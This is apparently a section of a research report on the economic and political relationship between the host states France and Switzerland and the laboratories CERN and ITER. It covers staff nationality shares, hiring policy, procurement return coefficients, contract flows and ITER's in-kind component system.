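The public record of intelligence work at either site is thin. It documents the interception of Hicheur's email and the system for collecting information on people who seek access to French nuclear sites. The Conseil d'État (2025) described CoSSeN's job as gathering and analysing intelligence on threats to nuclear security and passing it to other services. A decree of April 2024 set up a gendarmerie-run database for this purpose. The database includes people who apply to enter nuclear sites, so it presumably covers applicants at ITER. Anti-nuclear groups challenged the part of the decree about people involved in security incidents, and the court dismissed their case in July 2025.

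Article 19 of the 1955 agreement requires CERN to regularly send the Swiss foreign ministry lists of its officials and their families, with dates of birth, nationalities, Swiss addresses and the officials' grades. The agreement neither mentions nor forbids giving these lists to an intelligence service.

A host's intelligence service could do much more than this, such as monitor a scientist's private calls or recruit a technician to copy files. Article 11 forbids censorship of CERN's official communications but does not mention private ones. None of these legal texts or court cases shows that France or Switzerland has spied on either laboratory, though successful spying would leave little public trace. Both hosts also have little motive to spy, since they already share in the results.

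### Who decided that Russian institutes had to leave CERN

After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the CERN Council decided which scientists could continue to work at CERN. In June 2022 it resolved to end cooperation with Russia and Belarus when their five-year agreements expired. Meduza's *Concerning CERN* (2024) reports that Russians who already had CERN passes could stay until 30 November 2024, but that CERN would issue no new passes to people from Russian or Belarusian institutions. The Council took its final vote in December 2023, and the hosts had no special say in it.

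The decision applied to institutions rather than nationalities, and the resolution, quoted in World Nuclear News' *CERN's decision to end cooperation with Russian scientists criticised by Moscow*, left relations with Russian scientists at other institutes unchanged. About 1,000 scientists from institutes in Russia had worked at CERN before the invasion. In September 2024, fewer than 500 people still had ties to Russian institutes, according to a CERN spokesman quoted in The Moscow Times' *Some 500 scientists to be impacted* (2024).

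The Council's decision also determined scientists' residence rights. Physics Today's *With no end in sight for the war in Ukraine* (2024) reported that scientists who lost their connection with CERN would also lose their visas and have to leave. Some found posts at institutes elsewhere and could stay. About 100 doctoral students had to leave but kept access to CERN's data for a year to finish their work.

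This supports the treaty view of who formally decides, because the hosts' immigration rules gave effect to a choice the members had made together. But it is a weak test, because there is no public sign that either host disagreed. A better test would be a host refusing to issue cards to people the Council wanted to keep.

The nearest case is the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research at Dubna, north of Moscow. It is an international organization with 16 member countries, and several hundred of the scientists from Russia at CERN had come from there. The CERN Council kept its separate agreement with the institute in force, which caused controversy. France or Switzerland could have tried to keep Dubna's scientists out on security grounds, but neither is known to have done so.

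## How many staff and contractors come from the host states

French and Swiss citizens hold more than two-fifths of CERN's staff posts, although their governments pay about a sixth of its budget. In *Does the five-yearly review at CERN guarantee the laboratory's attractiveness?*, a presentation for CERN's Staff Association, Evrard (2025) divides each state's share of the staff by its share of the budget. A ratio of 1 means the two shares are equal. Germany pays about 20% of the budget and supplies 6% of the staff, a ratio of 0.30.

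| State | Share of members' contributions, 2026 | Ratio in 2020 | Ratio in 2024 | Approximate share of staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | 13.0% | 2.71 | 2.72 | 35% |
| Switzerland | 3.8% | 2.02 | 2.08 | 8% |
| United Kingdom | 15.1% | 0.50 | 0.49 | 7% |
| Germany | 20.4% | 0.33 | 0.30 | 6% |

The contributions come from CERN's scale for 2026. The last column is these contributions multiplied by the 2024 ratios, and it is approximate because the years differ.

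Some distant states, such as Greece (2.61) and Portugal (2.25), also have high ratios. But each pays only about 1% of the budget, so its ratio represents a few dozen people, while France's represents about 900.

### Technicians, engineers and visiting scientists

At the end of 2019, most of CERN's French staff were technicians or office workers, according to CERN (2020), which sorted all 2,660 staff by nationality, occupation and grade. The overall ratios have changed little since then, so the pattern is probably similar today.

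| Nationality | Grades 2–5 (1,148 people) | Grades 6–8 (1,282 people) | Grades 9–10 (230 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 59% | 22% | 12% |
| Swiss | 9% | 8% | 8% |
| British | 7% | 9% | 13% |
| German | 2% | 8% | 18% |
| Italian | 5% | 16% | 22% |

The lowest band consists mainly of technicians and office staff, and the middle one mainly of engineers and other professionals. French citizens held 341 of the 516 posts in grade 4 but only 5 of the 46 in grade 10. In the top two grades, France, Germany and Britain held shares of the posts fairly close to their shares of the budget, while Italy and Switzerland each held more than twice theirs. Swiss citizens were spread quite evenly across the grades.

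The split by occupation is similar. French citizens made up 60% of technical staff and 53% of office staff, but 18% of scientific and engineering staff and 8% of research physicists. Germans were 22% of the research physicists and 2% of the technical staff.

These figures exclude CERN's visiting scientists, whom it calls users. CERN had 12,428 users in 2019, of whom 6% were French and 2% Swiss. Italy and Germany each sent more users than the two hosts combined. The total had risen to 12,639 by the end of 2025, according to CERN's *Annual Progress Report of the Organization for the seventy-first financial year 2025* (2026).

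This gives the control view some support on who could run the machines. If France tried to operate the accelerators alone, most of the technicians who maintain them would be its own citizens. But it would have a much smaller share of the engineers who understand the equipment's design, and hardly any of the physicists who use the results. The French technicians would also have to agree to work for their government instead of CERN.

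### Who has run CERN

Robert Aymar of France, who served from 2004 to 2008, is the only one of CERN's seven Directors-General since 1989 to come from a host state. Three of the others have been Italian (Carlo Rubbia, Luciano Maiani and Fabiola Gianotti), two British (Christopher Llewellyn Smith and Mark Thomson, who took over in January 2026) and one German (Rolf-Dieter Heuer).

The Council also appoints the other directors, whom the Director-General proposes, according to CERN's environment reports. From 2021 to 2025 Gianotti's four directors were French, British, German and Danish. The French director, Raphaël Bello, was in charge of finance and human resources, so a French citizen had influence over money and hiring. But the member states appointed him through the Council, where France had one vote.

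### Local recruitment, pay and moving abroad

Local recruitment explains most of the French lead. In 2019, 651 of the 977 French staff had joined as local residents or without the allowance that CERN pays people it recruits from abroad. French and Swiss citizens made up 91% of all staff who joined this way. CERN had recruited the other 1,795 staff on international terms, and 18% of them were French and 5% Swiss. These shares are much closer to the two states' contributions, though still slightly higher.

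Germans made up only 9% of the staff on international terms, less than half of Germany's share of the budget, so local recruitment does not explain why there are so few of them.

Pay may be part of the reason. CERN compares its salaries in grades 1 to 3 with those of local employers, and its salaries in grades 4 to 10 with those in the member states that pay best. According to Evrard, surveys found that Swiss high-tech companies paid 41% more than CERN in 2010, 31% more in 2015 and 9% more in 2021. The Staff Association, which has an obvious interest in higher pay, argues that it would be the best way to attract people from underrepresented states. The ratios are broadly consistent with this argument, since those for Norway, Denmark and Sweden are all below 0.4 and those for Greece and Portugal are high. The Czech Republic and Slovenia are exceptions, with low ratios despite lower wages at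 home.

The imbalance began before 2007, when CERN made moving there less attractive by reducing its allowance for staff from abroad. The combined share of staff from eight northern and central European states, including Germany and Britain, had already fallen from 27% in 2002 to 24% in 2006. It was 19% in 2024.

People who already live near Geneva also avoid many of the difficulties of moving. Evrard lists suggestions from a staff survey, including more help with housing, better family support and faster decisions on permanent contracts. About 35% of staff had fixed-term contracts at the end of 2025. Someone in a nearby French town can take such a job without moving, while a candidate from Copenhagen might have to ask a partner to give up work. CERN introduced measures for couples with two careers after its 2015 review, but no figures show how many candidates a partner's job deters.

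Local candidates also have a language advantage, because CERN works in both French and English. Bello described dropping strict requirements for both languages from job advertisements as one way to attract people from underrepresented countries.

The statistics may slightly misstate the hosts' share, because they count each person under one nationality. They count someone with French and Italian passports as either French or Italian, and a German who has lived in France for thirty years as German. Such long-term residents may matter more to a host that wants local expertise than the official figures show.

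### Members with fewer posts push back

States whose share of CERN's jobs is smaller than their share of its budget have used their contributions to demand changes. Gianotti told staff in April 2024 that several of these states had openly said their support for the Future Circular Collider (FCC), CERN's proposed next machine, "might be contingent upon an improvement in their personnel returns." This was a serious warning, because Germany, Britain, the Netherlands and the three Scandinavian members together pay almost half of CERN's budget.

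CERN responded that year with a policy it calls conscious hiring. In *Conscious hiring at CERN*, Purvis (2024) shows how the department that manages the site proposed to apply it. The slides list eight underrepresented states, including Germany and Britain, and eight overrepresented ones, including both hosts. Under the proposal, citizens of overrepresented states could make up at most half of the candidates who reached the selection board for a fixed-term staff post, and the head of department would have to approve hiring any of them.

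The policy sets no quota for the people CERN finally hires, and each department can exempt posts that need both languages from the first day or local knowledge, such as familiarity with French or Swiss law. Many of these are probably the kinds of posts where French citizens are already most numerous. According to the slides, departments should also be honest about which vacancies are open and which ones they already have an internal candidate in mind for. Filling posts from within tends to preserve the existing mix of nationalities.

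CERN hired more people from several underrepresented member states during the policy's first year, Verth (2025) reported in *Report by the Chair of TREF*. TREF is the forum in which governments, managers and staff discuss employment conditions. It set up a working group on national shares of staff, which made 15 recommendations. Verth (2026) wrote in a later report of the same title that managers had promised figures on several of these recommendations for October.

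Change will be slow even if the policy works, because two-thirds of staff have permanent contracts. In 2019, before the policy began, French citizens already made up a smaller share of new staff (22%) than of those who left (39%). A separate programme aimed to limit each nationality to 25% of any department or group by the end of 2025. CERN reported that concentrations of a single nationality had become fewer and smaller, but French citizens hold so many posts that some departments must still be above the limit.

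The dependence view fits this dispute well. Citizens of the host states gained jobs because the laboratory was nearby, and the laboratory began to limit that advantage when other members threatened to withhold support for CERN's next machine.

### One labour law for contractors' workers

CERN's personnel statistics exclude employees of the companies that clean, maintain and repair the site, so they probably understate how much of the daily work local residents do. CERN's staff rules do not cover these workers either. From 1965, the law that applied to them depended on which side of the border they were working on.

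CERN's *Towards a new approach to the labour law applicable to contractors' personnel* (2010) gives the example of a painter who finishes a wall in a restaurant, then crosses the road to paint a door at the computer centre. The door is in the other host state, where different rules apply to working hours, leave and public holidays. Employers had trouble managing these changes, and workers could not be sure of their working conditions. CERN had about a hundred service contracts at the time.

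CERN, France and Switzerland signed an agreement on 18 October 2010 under which each new contract would be subject only to the labour law of the country where most of the work was to take place. If CERN expected a company to do 60% of its work on the Swiss side, Swiss law would cover its workers on the whole site. The company would have to tell its employees and subcontractors which law applied. The two hosts also agreed to amend their 1965 convention, and both parliaments had to ratify the agreements before they could take effect.

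Each host therefore agreed to let the other's labour law apply on its own territory, which neither would normally do, but neither let CERN write the rules for these workers. A French or Swiss law that shortened the working week, for example, would affect maintenance at CERN without a vote in the Council. It would also apply to every employer in the country, so it would be a clumsy way to put pressure on the laboratory.

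### ITER's European staff

ITER's annual reports count staff by member, so Euratom's total includes French citizens along with Germans, Italians and Spaniards. Euratom has usually supplied roughly two-thirds of the staff while paying about 45% of the construction cost, so its share of the staff is about 1.5 times its share of the cost. That is a clear advantage for Europe, but the totals do not show how much of it goes to France.

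The ITER Agreement requires the organization to appoint staff for their qualifications, while considering whether posts are adequately distributed relative to members' contributions. Europe also promised Japan a larger share of posts than Japan's contribution justified, as part of the bargain over the site. However, candidates from Asia or America have to move their families to another continent to work at ITER. ITER's working language is English, so speaking French helps less at work than it does at CERN, though French speakers' partners will still find it easier to get jobs in Provence.

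Contractors' workers outnumber ITER's own staff and are not counted in the staff totals. French companies can recruit nearby, but foreign companies also bring in workers, so the number of French workers among them cannot be inferred from the site's location.

ITER's first two Directors-General, Kaname Ikeda and Osamu Motojima, were Japanese. Bernard Bigot, who had run France's atomic energy commission, took over in 2015 and died in office in May 2022. Eisuke Tada, a Japanese deputy, filled in until Pietro Barabaschi, an Italian, succeeded Bigot that autumn.

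### Whether nationality affects decisions

No published study appears to have tested whether the nationality of staff changes what CERN or ITER decides. Researchers could compare the candidates chosen by mainly French selection boards with those chosen by mixed ones, or check whether groups with many French engineers place more orders with French companies. Without such tests, the number of French employees shows only that French citizens have had the chance to favour France.

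There is little sign of favouritism in the few relevant cases. Bigot came from the French nuclear establishment, but ASN still refused ITER permission to assemble its reactor while he was Director-General. At CERN, managers adopted hiring rules that count against French and Swiss candidates, even though these two nationalities make up a large part of the staff.

Influence over smaller decisions would be harder to detect. A technician who writes the specification for a pump may describe a familiar local supplier's model without intending to help France. Hundreds of such choices could add up to a real advantage for host-state companies, though not to control over the laboratory.

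## CERN contracts and the host states' share

Companies in France and Switzerland, like French and Swiss technicians, get more from CERN than their countries' contributions would suggest. Switzerland paid 3.6% of members' contributions between 1999 and 2024, and Swiss companies won about a quarter of the contracts. The gap is smaller for France, and much of it comes from electricity contracts. CERN's purchasing rules help companies from other member states compete, but they have had little visible effect on the Swiss gap.

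### How CERN measures a state's return

CERN measures how much a state gets back in contracts by its return coefficient, which is the state's share of CERN's contract spending divided by its share of contributions to CERN's budget. A state that pays 10% of the budget and whose companies receive 5% of the spending has a coefficient of 0.5. CERN calculates the coefficient over four calendar years, separately for on-site service contracts and "supplies". On-site service contracts are multi-year contracts for continuous work on the site, such as cleaning and maintenance. "Supplies" covers nearly everything else, including building work.

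A state counts as "well balanced" if it reaches the target, which is 1.0 for supplies and 0.4 for on-site services. The target for services is presumably lower because it is difficult to run a maintenance crew near Geneva from another country.

Both coefficients leave out utilities, purchases made with outside money and goods from non-member states, according to CERN's procurement report for 2025. The supplies coefficient also leaves out single orders below 2,000 Swiss francs. Goods count towards the country where the manufacturer made or last substantially transformed them. On-site services count towards the country where the company is established, according to CERN's *Group meeting (March 2024)* (2024). A Danish company that hired cleaners in Geneva would therefore add to Denmark's figure, which may be why Denmark scored 2.96 for services in 2019–2022.

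The table compares two periods, using figures from *Report on Procurement during the period 1 January to 31 December 2017* (Unnervik, 2018) and *Report on Procurement during the period 1 January to 31 December 2022* (Unnervik, 2023). CERN changed some of the exclusions in between, so small differences mean little.

| State | Supplies, 2014–2017 | Supplies, 2019–2022 | On-site services, 2014–2017 | On-site services, 2019–2022 |
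|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switzerland | 4.40 | 5.06 | 7.47 | 9.89 |
| France | 1.19 | 1.25 | 2.85 | 2.52 |
| Italy | 1.33 | 1.31 | 0.44 | 0.21 |
| Germany | 0.78 | 0.91 | 0.14 | 0.12 |
| United Kingdom | 0.49 | 0.41 | 0.48 | 0.44 |

In the later period Switzerland paid about 4% of contributions and France about 14%. Multiplying these shares by the coefficients shows that the hosts' companies received roughly three-quarters of the spending on on-site services and nearly two-fifths of that on supplies.

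The current list, CERN's *Member States’ Industrial Returns and Statuses*, applies from March 2026 to February 2027. It gives no coefficients, but both hosts are still above the target in both categories.

### How the rules favour states below target

CERN normally gives a contract to the lowest bidder that meets its requirements. But under its *Selection and Adjudication Criteria for Supply Contracts* (2025), companies offering goods from a state below target get a second chance at contracts above 100,000 francs.

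Suppose a Swiss company offers to make a set of valves for 1 million francs, a Belgian company asks for 1.15 million and a Norwegian one for 1.18 million. Belgium and Norway are both below target, and both bids are within 20% of the lowest. CERN asks the Belgian company whether it will do the work for 1 million. If it agrees, it gets the contract. Otherwise, CERN makes the Norwegian company the same offer. The Swiss company wins only if both refuse. To benefit from this rule, a bidder must source at least 60% of the contract's value from states below target. CERN can also split an order among such bidders and leave out the Swiss company.

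A stronger measure is limited tendering, in which CERN invites offers only from the states with the lowest coefficients. CERN used it rarely at first. Lara (2023), in *Discussion of proposed revisions of the Procurement Rules*, counted no limited tenders among 114 price enquiries in 2020 and 14 among 150 in 2022. According to *Draft of recommendations for improvement to the industrial return at CERN* (2018), CERN usually chose this method for smaller purchases that were neither strategic nor very complex.

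In June 2024 the Council extended limited tendering, previously for states with a coefficient below 0.4, to the twelve states with the lowest coefficients. CERN's *Guidelines for Limited Tendering* cap the extra cost when CERN runs an open tender alongside the limited one. For a contract above 1 million francs, CERN will pay at most 10% more than the best open offer. CERN doesn't expect to use limited tendering for on-site services, where the hosts' lead is greatest.

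The 2024 reform may also have helped the hosts by making it easier for CERN to choose suppliers on a combination of price and quality, known as best value for money. Under this method, companies from low-return states have no right to match the lowest price, and Lara told member states' representatives that CERN would ignore the country of origin. CERN first awarded construction contracts this way in 2025, and French and Swiss builders are strong competitors for such work.

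CERN reports that the number of states with a supplies coefficient below 0.4 has fallen to two, Norway and Israel. Unnervik reported five in early 2023, down from nine a year earlier. Part of the improvement comes from how CERN classifies its associate members, which pay less than full members. CERN stops placing orders in an associate state once its spending there on contracts and staff matches the state's contribution, and then counts the state as well balanced even if its coefficient is low. Ukraine, whose coefficient was 0.27 in 2020–2023, now counts as well balanced for this reason.

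Full members have no such ceiling. The price-matching rule also treats France, which is just above the target for supplies, the same as Switzerland, which is at five times the target.

### A count of 26 years of orders

The December 2025 WIFO study by Streicher and Gabelberger is the most complete account of where CERN's money goes. It draws on CERN's records of 40,000 to 90,000 orders a year from 1999 to 2024. Streicher and Gabelberger had ChatGPT propose how to match CERN's purchasing codes to standard economic categories, then checked the matches by hand. They published a journal version in May 2026.

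Members contributed an average of 1,089 million francs a year, and CERN's contracts totalled an average of 573 million a year. The franc amounts in this table are those totals multiplied by each state's share.

| | Switzerland | France | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of contributions | 3.6% | 14.7% | 20.5% |
| Share of contracts | 25.3% | 28.9% | 7.0% |
| Contributions per year | 39 million | 160 million | 223 million |
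| Contracts per year | 145 million | 166 million | 40 million |
| Contracts per franc contributed | 3.70 | 1.03 | 0.18 |

A state whose share of contracts equalled its share of contributions would have received about 53 centimes in contracts for each franc it contributed, because total contracts were worth about half as much as total contributions. France received nearly twice that amount per franc, and Switzerland received seven times that amount. Germany contributed about 183 million francs a year more than its companies received in orders.

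### From contracts to wages and profits

A contract's value is turnover for the winning company, which pays most of it to other companies. Suppose a Geneva company sells CERN a pump for 100,000 francs after spending 60,000 on a German motor, steel and other inputs. The remaining 40,000 is the company's value added. The company uses it to pay staff and cover wear on its machinery, and the rest is profit.

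Streicher and Gabelberger estimated these flows with an input-output model, which uses tables of what each industry buys from every other industry, at home and abroad. The model estimates the value added at CERN's contractors, then traces their purchases to their suppliers, those suppliers' own suppliers and so on. In this example, part of the 60,000 francs becomes wages at the German motor factory. Finally, the model adds the spending needed to replace worn-out equipment along the chain.

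| Share of the total | Switzerland | France | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts | 25.3% | 28.9% | 7.0% |
| Value added at contractors | 27.9% | 30.1% | 8.0% |
| Suppliers included | 18.6% | 23.5% | 9.2% |
| Replacement of equipment included | 16.5% | 22.5% | 9.3% |

The hosts' shares of value added are smaller than their shares of contracts because their companies buy much of what they need from other countries. Member states together won 94% of the contracts but received only 77% of the final value added. China won almost no contracts, yet its share of the value added rose from 0.5% to 5% over the period, as European manufacturers bought more Chinese parts.

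Contractors' value added came to 217 million francs a year, 38% of what CERN paid them. Swiss contractors kept about 61 million of the 145 million they received, before paying their employees. Even after the last step, Switzerland's 16.5% share is worth about 112 million francs a year, nearly three times its contribution. France's 22.5% share is worth about 153 million, slightly less than its contribution.

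These sums are not net gains to either country. The government pays the contribution, while the income goes to companies and their employees, many of whom would have found other work if CERN had been elsewhere. The model also uses industry averages instead of the accounts of CERN's suppliers, so its estimates don't reflect whether a particular Swiss contractor bought more abroad than is typical.

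Streicher and Gabelberger argue that the wide spread of benefits strengthens the case for admitting more members, a conclusion that suits CERN, which commissioned their study. But they also call the hosts' large share "contentious", a description CERN would have had little reason to want.

### Why the study and CERN's reports disagree

Germany's supplies coefficient was 0.91 in 2019–2022, close to the target, but its share of contracts in the WIFO study was only about a third of its share of contributions. Streicher and Gabelberger warn that their shares are not directly comparable with those in CERN's reports. They counted every order, including utilities and purchases that research teams paid for from their own accounts. They also combined supplies with on-site services, and Germany wins very little of the service work.

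The study also classifies an order by the supplier's nationality, while CERN classifies goods by where they were manufactured. If a dealer in Zurich sells CERN an oscilloscope from a German factory, the sale counts as Swiss in the study and German in CERN's coefficient. This difference could explain some of Switzerland's very high share, although nobody has published an estimate of how much.

The study's breakdown by product gives France 31.3% of contracts and Switzerland 26.6%, slightly more than its main table does. The difference is too small to affect the argument.

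### Is the imbalance unfair?

The British government, which pays the second-largest contribution, is one of those dissatisfied. The science ministry (DSIT)'s *UK strategy for engagement with CERN* describes the return on that investment as "below where we would like it to be". British companies won 6.2% of contracts in the WIFO study, while Britain paid 15.4% of contributions.

The usual reply is that CERN has to buy many things nearby. Streicher and Gabelberger give this explanation, with electricity, construction, repairs and security as the main examples. Hartley, then head of the CERN department in charge of procurement, made a similar point to member states' representatives in *Considerations on Holistic View of Return*. Local companies also show more interest in building work. Of the 48 companies that attended CERN's forum for construction companies in person in May 2023, 34 were French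 or Swiss (Lara 2024, *Report on Procurement for 2023*).

The study's breakdown by product makes it possible to check the reply. The percentages here are approximate, since they come from rounded figures.

| Type of purchase | Share of all contracts | French suppliers | Swiss suppliers | Others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity and other energy | 8.7% | 89% | 11% | 0% |
| Security services | 1.5% | 53% | 40% | 7% |
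| Repair and installation of machinery | 3.7% | 43% | 38% | 19% |
| Construction | 18.7% | 34% | 20% | 46% |
| Computers, electronics and optics | 14.3% | 15% | 38% | 47% |
| Electrical equipment | 11.8% | 22% | 6% | 72% |
| Other machinery | 9.1% | 22% | 24% | 54% |

The reply works well for energy, security and repairs but less well for construction, because companies from other countries won nearly half of that work. Spanish, British and Italian builders did particularly well, though they may have hired local workers and subcontractors.

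It also explains France's share much better than Switzerland's. The first four categories in the table made up just over half of what CERN bought from French suppliers, but only a quarter of what it bought from Swiss ones. Without those categories, Swiss companies still won about 30% of the remaining contracts. Unnervik's figures for 2017 support this. Switzerland's coefficient for supplies was highest in the departments for site management and safety, but it was still 1.59 in the beams department, where it was lowest.

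Dealers who resell foreign goods may account for part of this. But CERN's coefficient, which is based on place of manufacture, still implies that Switzerland supplied about a fifth of the goods and building work in 2019–2022. Swiss companies may be good at making what CERN needs. Bastianin and Del Bo found that a company's technology strongly affected its chance of winning an LHC order, and that CERN's rules for spreading contracts also mattered. Companies that make specialized equipment probably also benefit from being close to CERN's engineers, because they can discuss a design or fix a fault in person.

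Contracts are not the only benefit of membership, as Hartley pointed out. States also gain from research, training and new technology, and they disagree about how much weight each should have. A government that mainly wants its physicists to use the LHC may not mind much which countries' firms win the contracts.

### Utilities and the missing part of the coefficient

In 2017 CERN spent 61 million francs on utilities, according to an itemized list in Unnervik's report for that year. French suppliers received 52.3 million of this, including 47.6 million for EDF and 3.6 million for the grid operator, RTE. Swiss suppliers received 8.7 million, mostly for gas, water and mobile phones. Neither return coefficient includes this money, although the French part alone was about a third of France's average annual contribution.

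Leaving out energy makes France look closer to the target than it is. In the WIFO breakdown, France's share of contracts was 2.1 times its share of contributions with energy included and about 1.8 times without it. Switzerland's ratio rises from 7.4 to 7.8 when energy is left out, because it sells CERN little electricity.

The rules in CERN (2017) define an overall return coefficient that includes utilities, and CERN publishes it in the tables of its annual report. But the tender rules do not use it. Hartley acknowledged that discussion focuses on the supplies coefficient, even though supplies accounted for only 22% of CERN's budget in 2023.

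There is a reasonable case for the exclusion, because the price-matching rule would not help a Portuguese company take over CERN's water supply, and CERN would rely on the same power lines however it tendered. But the electricity itself is more open to competition. If a company from another country won the supply contract for 2027 and 2028, France's share of CERN's spending could fall sharply, though CERN would still depend on the French grid.

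### Whether contracts have brought influence

CERN's procurement rules directly affect French and Swiss companies, so they are a good place to look for host influence. The 2017 changes included revised procedures for spreading contracts. They needed the approval of two-thirds of all member states in the Council, so the two hosts could not have blocked them alone. The Council approved the 2024 changes unanimously. According to CERN's notes from March 2024, France was among the states that had praised the draft in the Finance Committee.

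If contract income had given the hosts much influence over purchasing, they would probably have resisted rules under which the lowest Swiss bidder can lose an order. But they may not have tried hard, since Swiss companies still win a large share and the 2024 reform also reduced paperwork for everyone. Still, the evidence fits the treaty view that contracts are ordinary business better than the idea that they give the hosts influence over CERN.

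The income seems to have given CERN some influence in Switzerland instead. SERI, the Swiss government's secretariat for research, tells the public that up to three times Switzerland's contribution comes back as contracts. Subilia and Atiek wrote to a federal minister on behalf of the Geneva chamber of commerce to support planning rules for CERN's future development, arguing that they could bring more contracts for Geneva companies and more jobs at CERN. As the dependence view predicts, a government that made trouble for CERN would have to answer to businesses at home.

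On-site services are a more plausible source of control than the money itself. In 2025 CERN signed three contracts for operating and maintaining cooling and ventilation systems, including those in its accelerator facilities. The accelerators cannot run for long without cooling. If a host ordered companies on its territory to stop this work, CERN might struggle to replace them quickly. Neither host is known to have done this, and contractors who maintain the cooling could not run the accelerators for a government. But CERN will rely more on outside companies during the present long shutdown, when it expects to spend much more on maintenance, building work and transport.

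## ITER's in-kind system and who gets the site contracts

CERN collects money from its members and then tries to spread its orders among their companies. ITER's members divided up the machine before construction began, and each contributes most of its share as parts, usually made at home, so every member gets factory work. The system does much less to spread the work that must be done on site, and French companies have won most of that.

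### How a member pays with a component

For each component or building, the ITER Organization signs a procurement arrangement with the domestic agency that will supply it. The arrangement includes technical specifications, a schedule, safety rules and the criteria for accepting the finished part, according to guidance from Fusion for Energy. Japan's agency alone had signed 800 design and manufacturing contracts with industry by 2019, according to the ITER Organization.

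The ITER Organization credits a member in an internal currency, the ITER unit of account, each time the member's agency reaches an agreed milestone and ITER accepts the work. It does not reimburse the agency for what it pays its contractors. *Sharing the ITER pie*, an early ITER Organization description of the system, explains that the members valued every component in these units when they divided up the work. A member that owes 9.1% of the construction has to supply parts and some cash that are together worth 9.1% of the total.

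Suppose Korea agrees to supply a part worth 10,000 units, and the factory's costs then double. Korea pays the extra and normally still gets credit for 10,000 units. Under this system, each member pays for its own cost overruns but not for those of other members.

An ITER coordinator quoted in the same article said that the organization and the agencies work "without a typical client/supplier relationship". As a result, ITER cannot simply switch to another supplier when an agency is late. The ITER Council can move a component from one member to another, but the agreement in the Official Journal of the European Union requires the consent of the members concerned, presumably including the one that would lose the work.

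### The vacuum vessel from factory to pit

Korea and Europe, for example, split the supply of the vacuum vessel's sectors. Korea's four came from Hyundai Heavy Industries, whose factory at Ulsan appears in ITER Organization's *Progrès en images 2013-2024* (2025). Europe's five came from a consortium led by the Italian company Ansaldo Nucleare. A notice in TED (2025), the EU's register of public contracts, values the consortium's contract at €272.9 million and still describes it as covering seven sectors, so two seem to have moved from Europe to Korea.

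A finished sector weighs about 440 tonnes and travels by sea to Marseille, then by special convoy to the site. In the assembly hall, crews raise it upright and fit thermal shields and two magnets of about 330 tonnes each around it. Six domestic agencies made superconducting cable for these magnets and sent it to two agencies, which wound it into coils. The assembled module therefore contains work from most of the members.

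*ITER Core Machine Assembly* (Reich and O'Loughlin, 2025) reports that one module took six months and ten days to build, a third of the time the first had needed. A crane lowers each finished module into the pit, where crews connect its magnets to those of its neighbours. The sectors will be welded into a closed ring later, if the regulator agrees.

Until the convoy leaves Marseille, French companies have little to do with the vessel. Their advantage begins at the site.

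### France's share of the contracts

When ITER's members divided the work among themselves, Europe took on nearly all of the buildings, infrastructure and power supplies, according to Fusion for Energy's *Europe signs major contract in the field of civil engineering*. The ITER Agreement also makes Euratom, as host party, responsible for services that would be hard to provide from far away, such as the canteen, medical care, buses, cleaning and gardening.

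The best figures on who benefits come from a 2026 study by the Italian research firm CSIL for Fusion for Energy (F4E). F4E paid its contractors €3.12 billion between 2018 and 2024, in 2024 prices. French companies received about 60% of this, or roughly €1.9 billion, followed by Italian companies with 20% and Spanish companies with 13%. Buildings, infrastructure and power supplies accounted for 53% of the payments, magnets for 9% and the vacuum vessel for 7%.

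Construction cannot explain the whole French share. Even if French companies had received every euro spent on buildings and power supplies, about 7% of the total would still have come from other work. The actual figure must be higher, since Spanish companies also worked on the buildings.

Distance from the site does not explain the rest of the pattern well either. Italy received half of what did not go to France, and Spain about a third. Germany, which also borders France, has 32.4% of the EU's industrial value added but won only 3.5% of the contracts.

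F4E has no equivalent of CERN's return coefficient and chooses suppliers without regard to what their governments pay. According to the study, this is probably the best approach for ITER, because the parts have to fit together and political balancing can raise costs, but several member states are unhappy about the imbalance. ITER has a strict rule for sharing work among its seven members but no rule for sharing Europe's portion among European countries, which gives the host its advantage.

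The study's economic model also suggests that much of France's gain comes at the expense of other European countries. F4E's total spending, including its cash payments to ITER, added an estimated €3.8 billion to the French economy over the seven years, compared with not spending the money. If governments had instead put the same amount into a general investment programme across Europe, France would have been €2.2 billion worse off, while Europe as a whole would have lost only €0.37 billion. Germany and Poland would each have gained about €0.5 billion.

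Figures for ITER as a whole are less reliable. An undated brochure from the ITER Organization puts the contracts directly connected with the site at more than €9 billion, over half of which went to French companies. But the local authority Métropole Aix-Marseille-Provence (2025) said in February that French companies had won 78% of ITER contracts. It did not say whether this was a share of the money or of the number of contracts. If it was the number, many small orders to local firms could explain the difference. There appears to be no published French share for the contracts that the ITER Organization signs itself.

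### Foreign companies on the site

Some of the most important work on the site has gone to companies from other countries. Since 2019 Framatome, a subsidiary of EDF, has helped assemble the reactor in a consortium with four Chinese partners, including China Nuclear Power Engineering and two fusion research institutes. In February 2024 ITER extended their contract to 2027 and added building the nine modules and placing them in the pit, according to the regional news site Gomet. An Italian company, SIMIC, fits the steel structures that hold the magnets together.

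The American company Westinghouse won the $180 million contract to weld the sectors together (samatharenigunta, 2025, *Westinghouse secures ITER fusion reactor assembly contract*). It had already helped make Europe's five sectors. Engineering News lists two earlier contracts for installing equipment around the reactor, but these may have changed when ITER reorganized its assembly contracts in 2023.

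| Work | Companies | Home countries |
|---|---|---|
| Building the modules and lowering them into the pit | Framatome, four Chinese partners, SIMIC | France, China, Italy |
| Welding the vessel | Westinghouse | United States |
| Engineering and supervision of buildings and site works, about €80 million | Assystem, Egis and Empresarios Agrupados (the b.NEXT consortium) | France, Spain |
| Installing heating, fuelling and diagnostic equipment (2019) | Fincantieri and partners | Italy |
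| Installing the reactor's main cooling system (2020) | Ponticelli, Cobra, Empresarios Agrupados | France, Spain |

A foreign company may still hire local people. Westinghouse told potential subcontractors at a business meeting that it had 250,000 hours of work to offer between late 2026 and mid-2030, of which 40% would be inspection and testing and 25% welding (Agence ITER France, 2026, *Opportunités des primo-contractants*). Assuming a 1,600-hour working year, that is about 40 full-time jobs over the period. They are useful jobs for the region, but a small part of a site where some 550 contractors employ 2,500 to 3,000 people, according to *Enjeux ITER* (Belpomo, 2026).

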